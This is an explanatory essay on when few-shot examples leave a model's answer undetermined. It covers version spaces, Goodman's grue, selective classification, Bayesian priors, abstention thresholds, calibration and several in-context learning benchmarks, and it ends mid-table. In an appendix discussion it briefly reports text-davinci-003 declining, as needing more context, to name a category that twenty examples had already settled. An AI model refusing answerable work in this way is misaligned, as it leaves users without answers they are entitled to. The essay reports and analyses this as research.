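# Whether language models abstain when examples allow more than one answer

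## When examples leave an answer undetermined

Few-shot prompting gives a large language model a task by example. The user puts a few worked input-output pairs, called few-shot examples, into the prompt and adds a new input. The model must then infer the task and supply the missing output. For example, someone who wants to sort product reviews might paste in three reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and a fourth with no label. The model works from the text of the prompt, without retraining. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes this ability, which is usually called in-context learning.

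Sometimes the examples fit more than one task. A model can then pick one and answer, or it can abstain. Here, abstaining means saying that the evidence does not determine the answer or asking for more evidence. Testing whether models abstain at the right times requires defining exactly when examples determine an answer, which is harder than it seems.

### Open rules and open answers

Suppose a prompt contains a single example, 2→4, and the new input 3. The rules x+2, 2x and x² all turn 2 into 4, but they turn 3 into 5, 6 and 9 respectively, so the example doesn't determine which answer is correct.

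A rule is consistent if it reproduces every example given. The version space is the set of all consistent rules within a stated class. The term goes back to Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977), which used it for a learning procedure that starts with a set of candidate rules and removes those that conflict with each new example. Suppose the class contains only x+2, 2x and x². All three fit the example 2→4, so all three are in the version space. Adding 3→6 leaves only 2x, because x+2 would give 5 and x² would give 9.

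An answer is underdetermined when the rules in the version space disagree on it. Given only 2→4, the three rules give three different answers for input 3. For input 0 they give 2, 0 and 0. Because two of the three agree, 0 is a better guess than any available for input 3, but the answer is still underdetermined because x+2 also fits the example and gives 2.

Examples can determine the answer even when they don't determine the rule. Suppose the candidate rules are x+2, 2x and x², and the only example is 0→0. The example rules out x+2 but not 2x or x². If the new input is 2, both remaining rules give 4, so the model can answer without knowing which one the user has in mind. A tester who required abstention here would mark a correct answer as a mistake.

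Mitchell's later textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, works through a larger case, in which a learner predicts the days on which a man called Aldo enjoys his water sport from six attributes such as sky, wind and humidity. The learner considers only rules that require particular values of some attributes, for instance "sunny, with strong wind". There are 973 distinct rules of this kind, and four examples rule out all but six. All six predict enjoyment on one new day and no enjoyment on another, so the learner can classify both days as confidently as if it had found the rule. On a third day, three rules predict enjoyment and three do not. On a fourth, two predict enjoyment and four do not.

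### Missing knowledge and bad examples

In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) separate questions that are ambiguous or incomplete from questions that a particular model lacks the knowledge to answer. A stranger's birthday is a gap in knowledge. The question has one right answer, but no pattern leads to it, so a model that was not trained on the date cannot work it out. The 2→4 question is ambiguous, because a model might know all of arithmetic and still have no grounds for preferring 6 to 9.

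A missing fact calls for looking something up, whereas rival rules call for another example. Mitchell's textbook chapter recommends asking about a case on which half the remaining rules predict yes and half no, since either answer then rules out half of them. When outputs are numbers, one question can rule out more. Asking for the output for 5 would distinguish all three rules (7, 10 or 25), while asking about 0 would leave both 2x and x² possible if the answer were 0. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make the general point in terms of experiments, saying that whether an uncertainty counts as reducible depends on what one is in a position to find out. The same uncertainty may therefore be reducible for a model that is allowed to ask a question but not for one that isn't.

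Noisy examples, meaning examples with errors in them, are a different and more misleading problem. Suppose the user means doubling but types 3→9 instead of 3→6. The examples 2→4 and 3→9 leave only x² in the class, so by the definitions above the answer is fully determined, even though x² is the wrong rule. According to Mitchell's chapter, a false example is certain to eliminate the true rule, and with enough further examples the learner will find that no rule is left. Here, adding the correct example 4→8 eliminates x² and leaves the version space empty. But a version space can also be empty because the true rule was never in the class, and the examples alone do not show which of the two has happened.

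### The objection from unlimited rules

The version space for 2→4 had three members because the class had three, and nothing in the prompt fixed that class. This is the weak point of the whole scheme. Consider every rule of the form

2x + k(x−2)(x−3),

with any number in place of k. At 2 and at 3 one of the brackets is zero, so the extra term vanishes and the rule gives 4 and 6 whatever k is. At input 4 it gives 8 + 2k. With k = 0 that is 8, with k = 1 it is 10, and some k will produce any number one cares to name. So even after 3→6, which seemed to settle everything, the answer for 4 is wide open. More examples do not help, because each can be met with another bracket. A curve through any finite set of points can go anywhere in between and beyond them.

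If every rule that fits the examples counts, no finite set of examples determines the answer for a new input, and a model that always abstained would always be right. Over-abstention, which means abstaining when the examples determine the answer, could not occur.

Philosophers have long known about this difficulty. Norton's *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (2004) traces it to Hume's remark that bread need not go on nourishing us just because it always has, and to Jevons, who in 1874 collected numerical patterns that held for a while and then broke down. The best-known version is Nelson Goodman's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the two descriptions fit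 the record equally well, but they give incompatible predictions for the next emerald first examined after t.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He defined a companion word, "bleen", with the colours exchanged, and pointed out that someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green". Which word looks contrived therefore depends on the starting vocabulary. Norton replies that this symmetry holds only in artificial settings, and that ordinarily we can use further facts to distinguish the two descriptions. Goodman's own solution was that people project "green" because they have a long record of projecting it.

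Mitchell's chapter reaches the same conclusion by counting. The Aldo example has 96 possible days, so a class containing every way of sorting them into good and bad has 2⁹⁶ members. For each rule that fits the examples and calls some unseen day good, another rule calls that day bad and agrees on all other days, so it fits the examples too. Every unseen day therefore splits the version space exactly in half, and a vote always ties. The chapter concludes that a learner without prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying anything new.

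That seems right, so any fair test of abstention needs an assumption from outside the examples. There are two standard ways to supply one.

### Declaring a class

One way to decide whether examples leave an answer undetermined is to state which rules are allowed. Swoyer (2003) concludes that all inductive inference, from a child learning a language to archaeology, needs something to restrict the hypotheses under consideration. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) give an exact policy for a stated class of rules. The policy answers an input when all the rules that fit the examples (the version space) agree on it, and abstains otherwise. If the class is x+2, 2x and x², and the only example is 2→4, all three rules fit. The policy therefore abstains on input 3, where the rules give 5, 6 and 9, and also on input 0, even though two of the three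 agree. Adding the example 3→6 leaves only 2x, so the policy then answers every input.

If the true rule is in the class and the examples contain no errors, this policy never gives a wrong answer, because the true rule is among those that agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other policy with the same guarantee answers more questions. If a policy answers where two consistent rules disagree, its answer is wrong under at least one of them, and the examples cannot exclude that rule, so the policy lacks the guarantee. The theorem covers yes-or-no labels, but this step also works for numbers.

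For a finite class of rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener give a lower bound on the share of questions this cautious policy will answer, assuming that examples and questions come at random from the same source. With ten rules and 100 examples, the bound is about 90% of questions, with 95% probability. With five examples, the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing, and few-shot prompts usually have closer to five examples than 100. With an infinite class, the policy can abstain on every new question, however many examples it has seen. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct such a case using only straight lines that divide points on a plane.

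The guarantee also holds only if the class contains the user's real rule. If that rule is x² − 3x + 6, which is the bent rule above with k = 1, the small class doesn't contain it. Only 2x in that class fits 2→4 and 3→6, so the policy answers 8 for input 4, but the correct answer is 10. A test can avoid this problem by stating its class in the prompt, as the benchmark SILICA does. Ordinary prompts don't specify a class, so the judgment that a model should have abstained depends partly on which alternative rules the tester chose to consider.

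### Weighing the rules

The other way is to admit all the strange rules but give them little weight. Each rule gets a prior probability, its weight before any examples arrive, and Bayes' theorem then updates it:

P(rule | examples) = P(examples | rule) × P(rule) / P(examples).

If the rules are exact, the examples contain no errors and the inputs were chosen independently of the rule, the factor P(examples | rule) is 1 for a rule that fits the examples and 0 for one that doesn't. The calculation therefore removes the rules that don't fit and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. Suppose x+2, 2x and x² each have a prior of 0.33, and all other rules share the remaining 0.01. The examples 2→4 and 3→6 rule out x+2 and x². Infinitely many other rules still fit, but their priors total at most 0.01, so the probability of 2x is at least 0.33/0.34, or about 97%.

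Bandyopadhayay, Boik and Vineberg (1996) defend this approach for curve fitting, reading the prior as a measure of a theory's simplicity and P(examples | rule), the likelihood, as a measure of its fit. The obvious complaint is that the prior has to come from somewhere. Goodman's point about vocabulary returns here, since a rule that is short in one language may be long in another. The abstract of *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* describes the traditional view that the data do not indicate a curve's form at all, and sets against it a result by Akaike from 1973, by which data can support one form over another through an estimate of how accurately each will predict. That may well be an answer for a laboratory with hundreds of measurements. With one or two examples there is hardly anything to estimate from, and the prior does most of the work. (The number game,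 a task about sets of numbers, supplies a fuller worked calculation.)

The two approaches treat input 0 differently. Given 2→4 and equal priors on just the three rules, the answer 0 has probability 2/3 because two of the rules give 0. El-Yaniv and Wiener's policy abstains because the third rule, x+2, gives 2. On the Bayesian account, whether to answer 0 depends on how bad a mistake would be.

### When a guess is worth making

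Let a right answer earn g and a wrong answer cost c, and let abstaining earn nothing. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

pg − (1−p)c.

This is positive when p(g+c) > c, so the model should answer when

p > c/(g+c).

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the principle behind rules of this kind to Chow's 1970 work. The scoring schemes now in use for language models are special cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of t/(1−t) for a wrong one, which is 3 points at t = 0.75. Putting g = 1 and c = t/(1−t) into the formula gives a threshold of t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1−τ for a right answer and subtracts τ for a wrong one, so the threshold is τ.

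With equal priors on the three rules, the best guess for input 3 has probability 1/3 and the best guess for input 0 has probability 2/3. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the threshold is 1/2, and the model should answer 0 for input 0 and abstain on input 3. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points, the model should abstain on both. If a wrong answer loses no points, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that most popular benchmarks work this way, because they score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. As the penalty c grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1, which gives El-Yaniv and Wiener's policy of answering only when all the rules consistent with the examples give the same answer.

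All this assumes that the model has a usable estimate of p, its chance of success. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that a scoring rule gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that it knows p. Moon likewise writes that following a threshold requires having a usable estimate of p, applying the threshold to that estimate, and being able to abstain.

### Measuring confidence

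Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model reports in words or numbers. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites Dawid's 1982 account of a weather forecaster, in which it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other figure. It also reprints OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the plausible replies were the letters A to D and did not include abstaining. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning. These results cover one old model on one kind of question, so they are weak evidence about underdetermined answers or current models.

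The usual summary figure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all answers. Here is an invented model with 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Success rate | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
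|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 | 4.5 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 64 | 64% | | ECE = 17 |

The model is overconfident by 17 percentage points on average, which lowers its score under a confidence threshold. With a penalty of 3 for each mistake, it should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. It therefore gives the 50 answers it rates at 95%, and gets 35 right and 15 wrong. Its score is 35 − 45 = −10, whereas abstaining throughout would have scored zero.

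A well-known limitation of ECE is that it does not measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. If the same model attached 64% confidence to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which questions to leave unanswered. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The model in the table scores about 0.57, little better than chance. Relabelling its groups as 70%, 60% and 55% would reduce ECE to zero but leave AUROC unchanged, because the groups would stay in the same order.

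### A weak guess and an open question

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score does not show whether the examples determine the answer. Given 2→4 and the input 3, one model might output "6, with 33% confidence", while another might output "The example fits adding 2, doubling and squaring, and does not determine which rule applies". *SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) rightly treats these as different outputs. Confidence concerns the chance that a particular model's answer is right, whereas underdetermination depends on the examples, the question and the class of rules, and so is the same for any model.

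A model can therefore be unsure of an answer that the examples settle, or confident in one that they leave open. A model that has correctly inferred a rule may still be only 33% sure of its result because the rule calls for a long multiplication that it often gets wrong. The examples determine that answer, so the remedy is to check the arithmetic. A model with a strong prior in favour of doubling may be 90% sure that 3 gives 6 after seeing 2→4, perhaps with good reason if its users nearly always mean doubling, but adding 2 and squaring fit the example equally well. A user cannot tell from the confidence figure alone which of these situations has arisen. Someone who reads "6, with 33% confidence" can accept or reject the guess, while someone who learns that three rules fit can supply the output for 5 to show which rule is meant.

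## Text classification with two features that always occur together

One way to avoid the problem of unlimited rules is to build exactly two rules into the examples. Suppose a prompt contains eight favourable film reviews, all labelled 1, and eight hostile restaurant reviews, all labelled 0. The label could stand for the reviewer's opinion or for the subject of the review, and all sixteen examples fit both rules. A favourable restaurant review distinguishes the two rules, because it should be labelled 1 if the label depends on opinion and 0 if it depends on subject.

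Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, give this design its general form. Call the two rules h₁ and h₂. They agree on every example and disagree on every test item. If f(x) is the label a model gives to item x, then

h₁-accuracy = share of test items on which f(x) = h₁(x).

With only two labels, an answer that doesn't match h₁ must match h₂, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. A score near 100% or 0% shows a clear preference. A score of 50% is harder to interpret, since it could come from a model that has no preference or from one that detects neither feature and guesses.

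The version space here contains two rules that disagree on every test item, so El-Yaniv and Wiener's cautious policy would always abstain. The models could not abstain, because Si and colleagues recorded whichever of the two labels the model gave the higher probability. Even a model strongly inclined to reply "it could be either" would be recorded as choosing one. The design can therefore show which rule a model favors and, if the tester adds examples that separate the rules, how fast the model abandons the wrong one, but not whether the model detected that there were two rules. A model that always classifies by opinion scores 100% if the tester intended opinion and 0% if the tester intended subject matter, although the prompt and the model's understanding are the same in both cases.

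### AmbiBench

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built a benchmark called AmbiBench from short template sentences. Each sentence carries two features, and one of them decides whether the label is X or Y. The six features come in three fixed pairs, which makes six tasks:

| First feature | Second feature | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Human or animal subject | Indoor or outdoor location | The duck is in the canyon. |
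| Religious or secular leader | "He" or "she" | He is in the museum with the rabbi. |
| Proper or common noun | Negation or affirmation | Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio. |

In the first experiment, each prompt gave two labeled examples and a third sentence to label. One prompt labels a hawk in a canyon X and a director in a museum Y, then asks about a hiker in a meadow. The hiker is human like the director, which suggests Y, but the meadow is outdoors like the canyon, which suggests X. An instruction above the examples either named the deciding feature or replaced it with the words "category withheld". This is close to a test of abstention, since the answer is determined only when the feature is named, but only X or Y could count as correct.

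When they weren't told which feature the tester had in mind, people and many of the models scored about 50%. Anyone who answers only X or Y must average 50% over a pair of tasks, because the prompts look the same whichever feature the tester has in mind. Some models, including OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models, scored lower because they often wrote something else, such as Z.

Oddly, people scored 100% when the hidden feature was negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially noticeable to people. That seems plausible, but favoring negation would produce wrong answers whenever the hidden feature was the proper noun, so the perfect score reflects a preference that happened to match the tester's. The score also comes from few people, since 84 participants covered twelve conditions.

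When the feature was named, people scored perfectly on all but one task, and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. OpenAI had trained both on human feedback, meaning data in which people demonstrated or rated good responses. Every other model did fairly badly, including the 175-billion-parameter davinci, which had no such training, and smaller models that had it. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that good performance requires both scale and human feedback. But OpenAI had not released the sizes of its feedback-trained models, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

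The second experiment measured how quickly examples correct a wrong guess. Models and people labelled twenty sentences in a row. They were never told which feature determined the label, but they saw the right label after each sentence. This time the two features varied independently, so each new sentence had a 1/2 chance of differing from the first in exactly one feature, which would rule out one of the two rules. The chance that both rules still fit after n examples is therefore (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, or 1/16 after five examples and about one in 500,000 after twenty.

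Tamkin and colleagues compared humans and models with an ideal learner that performs at chance until the examples single out the feature, and perfectly after that. This understates what an ideal learner could do. If a new sentence matches an earlier one on both features, or differs from it on both, the two possible rules give it the same label, so a learner can answer correctly without knowing which rule is right. After one example, half of all new sentences are like this, so a learner that tracked which rules still fit the examples would average 75% rather than 50%. The models did much worse than even the ideal learner that Tamkin and colleagues described.

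The best model, text-davinci-002, beat the 96 human participants, who did about as well as the small GPT-3 model curie. Tamkin and colleagues warn that people may have tired over the twenty sentences. Curie also beat the far larger davinci, but human-feedback training made curie worse and davinci much better, so it is hard to draw a simple conclusion about the effect of scale.

One possible explanation for the success of text-davinci-002 is that its feedback data included prompts with ambiguous examples. To test this, Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci (trained it a little further) on 272 prompts covering four of the features, then tested it on the remaining pair. It caught up with text-davinci-002 in all three ways of splitting the features, and it appeared to do better over the first eight examples. A control model trained on similar sentences, but with one feature held constant in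 each prompt, did not improve. The improvement therefore came from practice with rival features, and it carried over to features that were absent from the fine-tuning prompts. However, the right answer in training was always X or Y. The training taught the model to use examples that separate the features sooner, but it did not reward abstaining before those examples appeared.

The closest thing to abstention in this work is in an appendix. Tamkin and colleagues gave models twenty examples and then asked them to name the withheld category. text-davinci-003 often replied that the question could not be answered without further context, and they reworded it to ask for a best guess. The twenty examples were almost certainly enough to determine the category, so the reply looks like over-abstention, although asking about something "withheld" makes such a reply more likely. Even after the rewording,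 the model struggled to name most of the categories, although it labelled the sentences well.

A second appendix tests the same problem in an office setting. Two examples turn requests for online storage into commands, and both happen to involve Japanese names and a data centre in Japan. The next request is for someone called Margaret Richards. text-davinci-002 sometimes kept the Japanese data centre, but changed it far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of the same origin made the model almost always right. Without that example, a user would still have received a working command, whichever data centre the model chose.

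### Which features GPT-3 preferred

Si and colleagues ran their review test and similar tests on davinci and text-davinci-002 in January 2023. They compared the feature that a dataset's labels normally record with alternatives such as length, capital letters or the source of the text. Each prompt had sixteen examples, and each comparison used 1,200 test items.

Both models strongly favoured sentiment. Averaged over the alternatives, davinci followed it on 89% of test items and text-davinci-002 on 97%. On comments labelled for toxicity, neither model had much of a preference on average. The models differed on tasks with two texts. When the two features were whether one sentence follows from another and something shallower, such as word overlap, davinci used the logical relation 32% of the time and text-davinci-002 66%. Questions about a passage gave a similar split, 38% against 73%. Si and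 colleagues suggest that instruction training had exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. If so, its better scores reflect familiarity with what people usually want from such data, which helps most users but hinders those who want something else.

They then tried four ways of steering the models towards the less usual feature. They replaced half of the examples with ones for which the two rules gave different labels, used meaningful label words (such as "short" and "long" instead of 1 and 0), stated the rule in an instruction, or added a sentence of explanation to each example. The table gives the share of test items on which text-davinci-002 followed the intended feature when the other feature was sentiment.

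| Intended feature | No change | Separating examples | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% |
| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% |

Sentiment easily beats all four features in the first column, but the second column shows that the features differ. Eight separating examples moved the model almost completely from sentiment to subject matter but had almost no effect for punctuation. In the punctuation case, the sentiment rule contradicts half of the examples in the prompt, so only the punctuation rule fits and the answer is determined. The model still got it wrong 98% of the time. It failed to use the evidence it had, which is a different fault from guessing when evidence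 is lacking, and a test with only ambiguous examples cannot distinguish the two. Part of the reason may be that the model barely detects how a review ends. Explanations brought the model to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

Instructions worked much better on text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow them, than on davinci. Averaged over all the datasets, stating the less usual rule raised text-davinci-002's agreement with that rule by 24 points and lowered davinci's by 2 points.

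### Hindsight neglect

In the review test, the labels 1 and 0 had no meaning of their own. The question in the hindsight neglect task is written in ordinary English, so its wording favours one rule even though the examples fit two. An anonymous entrant submitted the task to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the winning entries.

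The prompt contains ten solved questions about bets. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses $900. Did he make the right decision? The answer given is no, and the expected value bears this out:

0.91 × (−900) + 0.09 × 5 = −$818.55.

In all ten examples, the good bets win and the bad bets lose, so a model could reproduce every answer by checking whether the player came out ahead. In the final question, David wins a bet that had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. The bet's expected value is −$46.70, so the intended answer is no, but checking whether he came out ahead gives yes.

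The examples alone do not settle this. But the question is about the decision, which a person would normally take as a reason to look at the odds. Norton relies on this sort of further fact to tell "green" from "grue".

The smallest models scored around chance and larger ones fell below it. Accuracy dropped across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) found a similar dip in Google's PaLM models, which scored 46.7% at 1 billion parameters, 20.0% at 8 billion, 44.8% at 62 billion and 88.3% at 540 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model was arguably better at inferring from examples than the 1-billion-parameter model, despite its lower score, because it had found a rule that fitted all ten examples and mostly kept to it, while the smaller model was probably guessing.

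The reason the largest models recovered is less clear. *Inverse Scaling* suggests that they infer the task from the instructions and rely less on the examples. Wei and colleagues propose that large models can ignore an easier "distractor" task, though they call this speculative. Either way, GPT-4's 100% score shows that it chose expected value every time, but not whether it detected that the winnings also fitted the examples.

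Wei and colleagues also put one complete solved prompt before the test prompt. The last bet in the solved prompt distinguished the rules by contradicting the outcome rule. The 8-billion-parameter model's score barely changed, to 21.3%. When the solved prompt also included step-by-step reasoning, the same model reached 56.5% and the largest reached 97.1%. Such reasoning did not always help in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), which applied the same design to grammar, using examples that fitted both a rule about sentence structure and a rule about word position. It improved accuracy on items that resembled the examples but often reduced it on items that did not.

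### Newer versions of the test

All of these models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the design is still in use. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), a model was shown that [2,5] gives 2 and [4,3] gives 4, which fits both "take the first number" and "take the even number". With examples like these, it picked the even number 0% of the time. When the second example was [3,4] gives 4, which rules out "take the first number", it picked the even number 94% of the time. Inside the network, the ambiguous prompts activated the components that serve the first-number task and weakened the signal for the even-number task, which may explain the difference.

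The experiment reports the 0% as a failure caused by ambiguity. But the first number is just as good an answer by those examples, and had the testers intended it, the same behaviour would presumably have scored close to 100%. (Preferences among numerical rules come up again with the number game.)

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, ask how much each example contributes. They point out that Japan→Tokyo and France→Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", but these rules give different answers for the United States. Australia→Sydney and Turkey→Istanbul each rule out "capital". The number of examples that separate the rules is what counts, and a long prompt may contain none.

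They make this exact with arithmetic modulo 17, in which one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. The possible rules are adding, subtracting and multiplying two numbers, and the true rule is adding. An example built on 0 and 0 gives 0 under all three, so any number of copies leaves the probabilities where they started. Other inputs give three different results. Each output is right with probability 0.95, and the remaining 0.05 is spread evenly over the other sixteen values, or 0.003125 each. The correct output is then 0.95/0.003125 = 304 times as likely under the true rule as under a given rival. Allowing for the rare error that happens to favour that rival, a separating example adds on average

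(0.95 − 0.003125) × ln 304 ≈ 5.41

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true rule. If only a quarter of the examples separate the rules, the average gain per example is a quarter of that.

With that mixture and 16 examples, an exact Bayesian calculation assigns a total probability of about 1% to the wrong rules. Small neural networks that Tong and colleagues trained on the task still had an error of about 29% after 16 examples and about 5% after 64. The networks learned from the examples that separated the two features, but far more slowly than an exact Bayesian learner would.

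Tong and colleagues tested two of Alibaba's open-weight language models, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B, on two tasks. In one, the model had to name a sport associated with a given country, and in the other, a person associated with a given company, such as its founder. For each task they assembled ten ambiguous pairs, which several rules could explain, and ten identifying pairs, which pointed more clearly to one rule. The test questions were the same for both sets. Each cell below gives accuracy with ambiguous examples, then with identifying ones.

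| Task and model | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, 30B | 12.2% / 17.6% | 15.1% / 41.0% | 16.4% / 55.9% |
| Sport, 235B | 26.5% / 42.1% | 26.7% / 54.2% | 20.2% / 60.2% |
| Person, 30B | 73.5% / 90.8% | 77.5% / 95.0% | 82.0% / 99.0% |
| Person, 235B | 71.3% / 94.0% | 70.8% / 93.1% | 64.8% / 84.5% |

Identifying examples did better than ambiguous ones in every comparison. On the sport task, the gap widened steeply with more examples, because adding identifying examples kept helping and adding ambiguous ones hardly did. Tong and colleagues write that the gap generally grows with the number of examples, but on the person task it stayed at about 17 points for the smaller model and narrowed slightly for the larger one.

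This evidence is looser than the evidence from arithmetic. Tong and colleagues sorted the pairs by how distinctive the association was but did not list the rival rules, so answers can't be checked against a version space. The pools may also differ in how familiar their pairs are to the models. The larger model's 20.2% on sports, with eight ambiguous examples, mixes at least two kinds of answer, sports that fit some other reasonable rule and sports that fit none. The prompt asked for a single sport, so a reply saying that several would fit could only have counted as a third kind of error.

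## The number game, and patterns reported in random numbers

In the number game, a player sees a few whole numbers between 1 and 100 and judges whether another number belongs with them. Players are usually told that a computer program produces the numbers by an unknown rule. For example, they might be told that it has produced 2, 16 and 4, then asked whether it will also produce 12. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum introduced the game in 1999. In 2016 Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi published the answers of 606 people, who together judged every number from 1 to 100 against 255 sets of one to four examples. Most number-game experiments on language models reuse those sets.

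The testers designed the film and restaurant reviews to fit two rules. The number game has no fixed list of rules and usually no single right answer. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, found that GPT-4 judged such cases quite differently from people, but did not count this as an error because nothing determines whether 30 belongs with 60. Players of the number game also can't propose a number to test, as players of the 2-4-6 task can.

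### The size principle

With the rules x+2, 2x and x², every rule that fitted the examples had the same likelihood, P(examples | rule) = 1, because the user chose the inputs without regard to the rule. In the number game the program draws its examples from the hidden set itself. If it draws them at random, any particular member of a set of 50 comes up with probability 1/50. For n examples that all belong to the set,

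P(examples | rule) = (1/size)ⁿ,

and the likelihood is 0 if any example lies outside it. This is the size principle, which Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, took as their standard for testing models. A rule that covers fewer numbers gains more from each example that fits it.

The earlier examples, 2, 16 and 4, fit both "powers of two" and "even numbers", but three powers of two in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the rule were "even numbers". There are 7 powers of two up to 100 (counting 1) and 50 even numbers, so one example favours powers of two by a factor of 50/7, or about 7. Three examples favour them by (50/7)³, or about 364.

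All this depends on the examples being random draws from the set. If somebody had picked 2, 16 and 4 before checking that the program accepts them, the size of the set wouldn't matter. In the usual prompt, players read only that a program produces integers and has produced these, so a player who ignores set size is not necessarily making a mistake.

### The case of 15, 39, 35

Suppose the program has produced 15, 39 and 35, and the query is 41. The table compares two rules. The rules and their priors are illustrative.

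| Rule | Members | Prior | (1/size)³ | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Contains 41? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers up to 100 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.0000080 | 0.0000064 | 0.46 | Yes |
| Numbers from 10 to 39 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.0000370 | 0.0000074 | 0.54 | No |

The probability that a number belongs is the total posterior of the rules that contain it. Only the odd rule contains 41, so the probability that 41 belongs is about 0.46, close to even. Each example that fits both rules multiplies the odds on the odd rule by 30/50, which lowers its probability from 0.80 to 0.71, 0.59 and then 0.46. If examples only eliminated the rules they contradict, that probability would still be 0.80, and "yes" would look like a fairly safe answer.

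The two rules disagree about 41, so that answer is underdetermined. They agree about 21, which is odd and lies between 10 and 39.

The probability of 41 depends on the list of rules. If the list includes "odd numbers from 15 to 39", which has 13 members, with a prior of 0.02 taken from the odd rule's prior, the probability of 41 drops to about 0.27. Padmanabhan and colleagues used 33 rules about parity, divisibility, final digits, primes and powers, and none about ranges. Only "odd" on their list fits 15, 39 and 35, so the probability of 41 is 1.

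*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts 258 psychology experiments into a common format to compare models with human participants, and reports how both answered this item. Two of the 11 people who judged 41 (18%) called it likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, on the grounds that the numbers so far were odd and 41 is odd too. Wu and colleagues conclude that people hedge between "odd" and "in the teens and thirties", whereas the models commit to the first compact rule that fits.

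That may be right, but this item is weak evidence for it. Wu and colleagues found the item by ranking items on how far the models departed from a clear human consensus, and they call their examples illustrative rather than representative. Only eleven people answered, and if each had a 46% chance of saying yes, two or fewer would do so about 6% of the time. Nine of the eleven said no, which also shows little hedging.

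### Results over all 255 sets

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, make an aggregate comparison using an older model, OpenAI's o1-mini. They gave it all 255 sets, asked about every number from 1 to 100, and repeated this ten times, encouraging direct yes-or-no answers. They then compared o1-mini's answers and the human data with a Bayesian model whose rules included arithmetical ones and every possible range of numbers.

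Bazigaran and Sohn measure distance on a scale from 0, for identical answers, to 1. When arithmetical rules and ranges had equal prior weight, people's answers were 0.36 from the Bayesian model's and o1-mini's were 0.56 from it. The best-fitting weighting put 90% of the prior on arithmetical rules for people and 100% for o1-mini, leaving none for ranges. This is consistent with the 41 item, where the newer models also seem to have ignored the range.

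With a single example, however, o1-mini was far more cautious than people. When given only 15, it accepted few other numbers, while people also accepted nearby numbers and multiples of 5. The gap narrowed with more examples. With four, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

To find out why, Bazigaran and Sohn changed parts of the Bayesian model one at a time. Smaller distances mean a better match.

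| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
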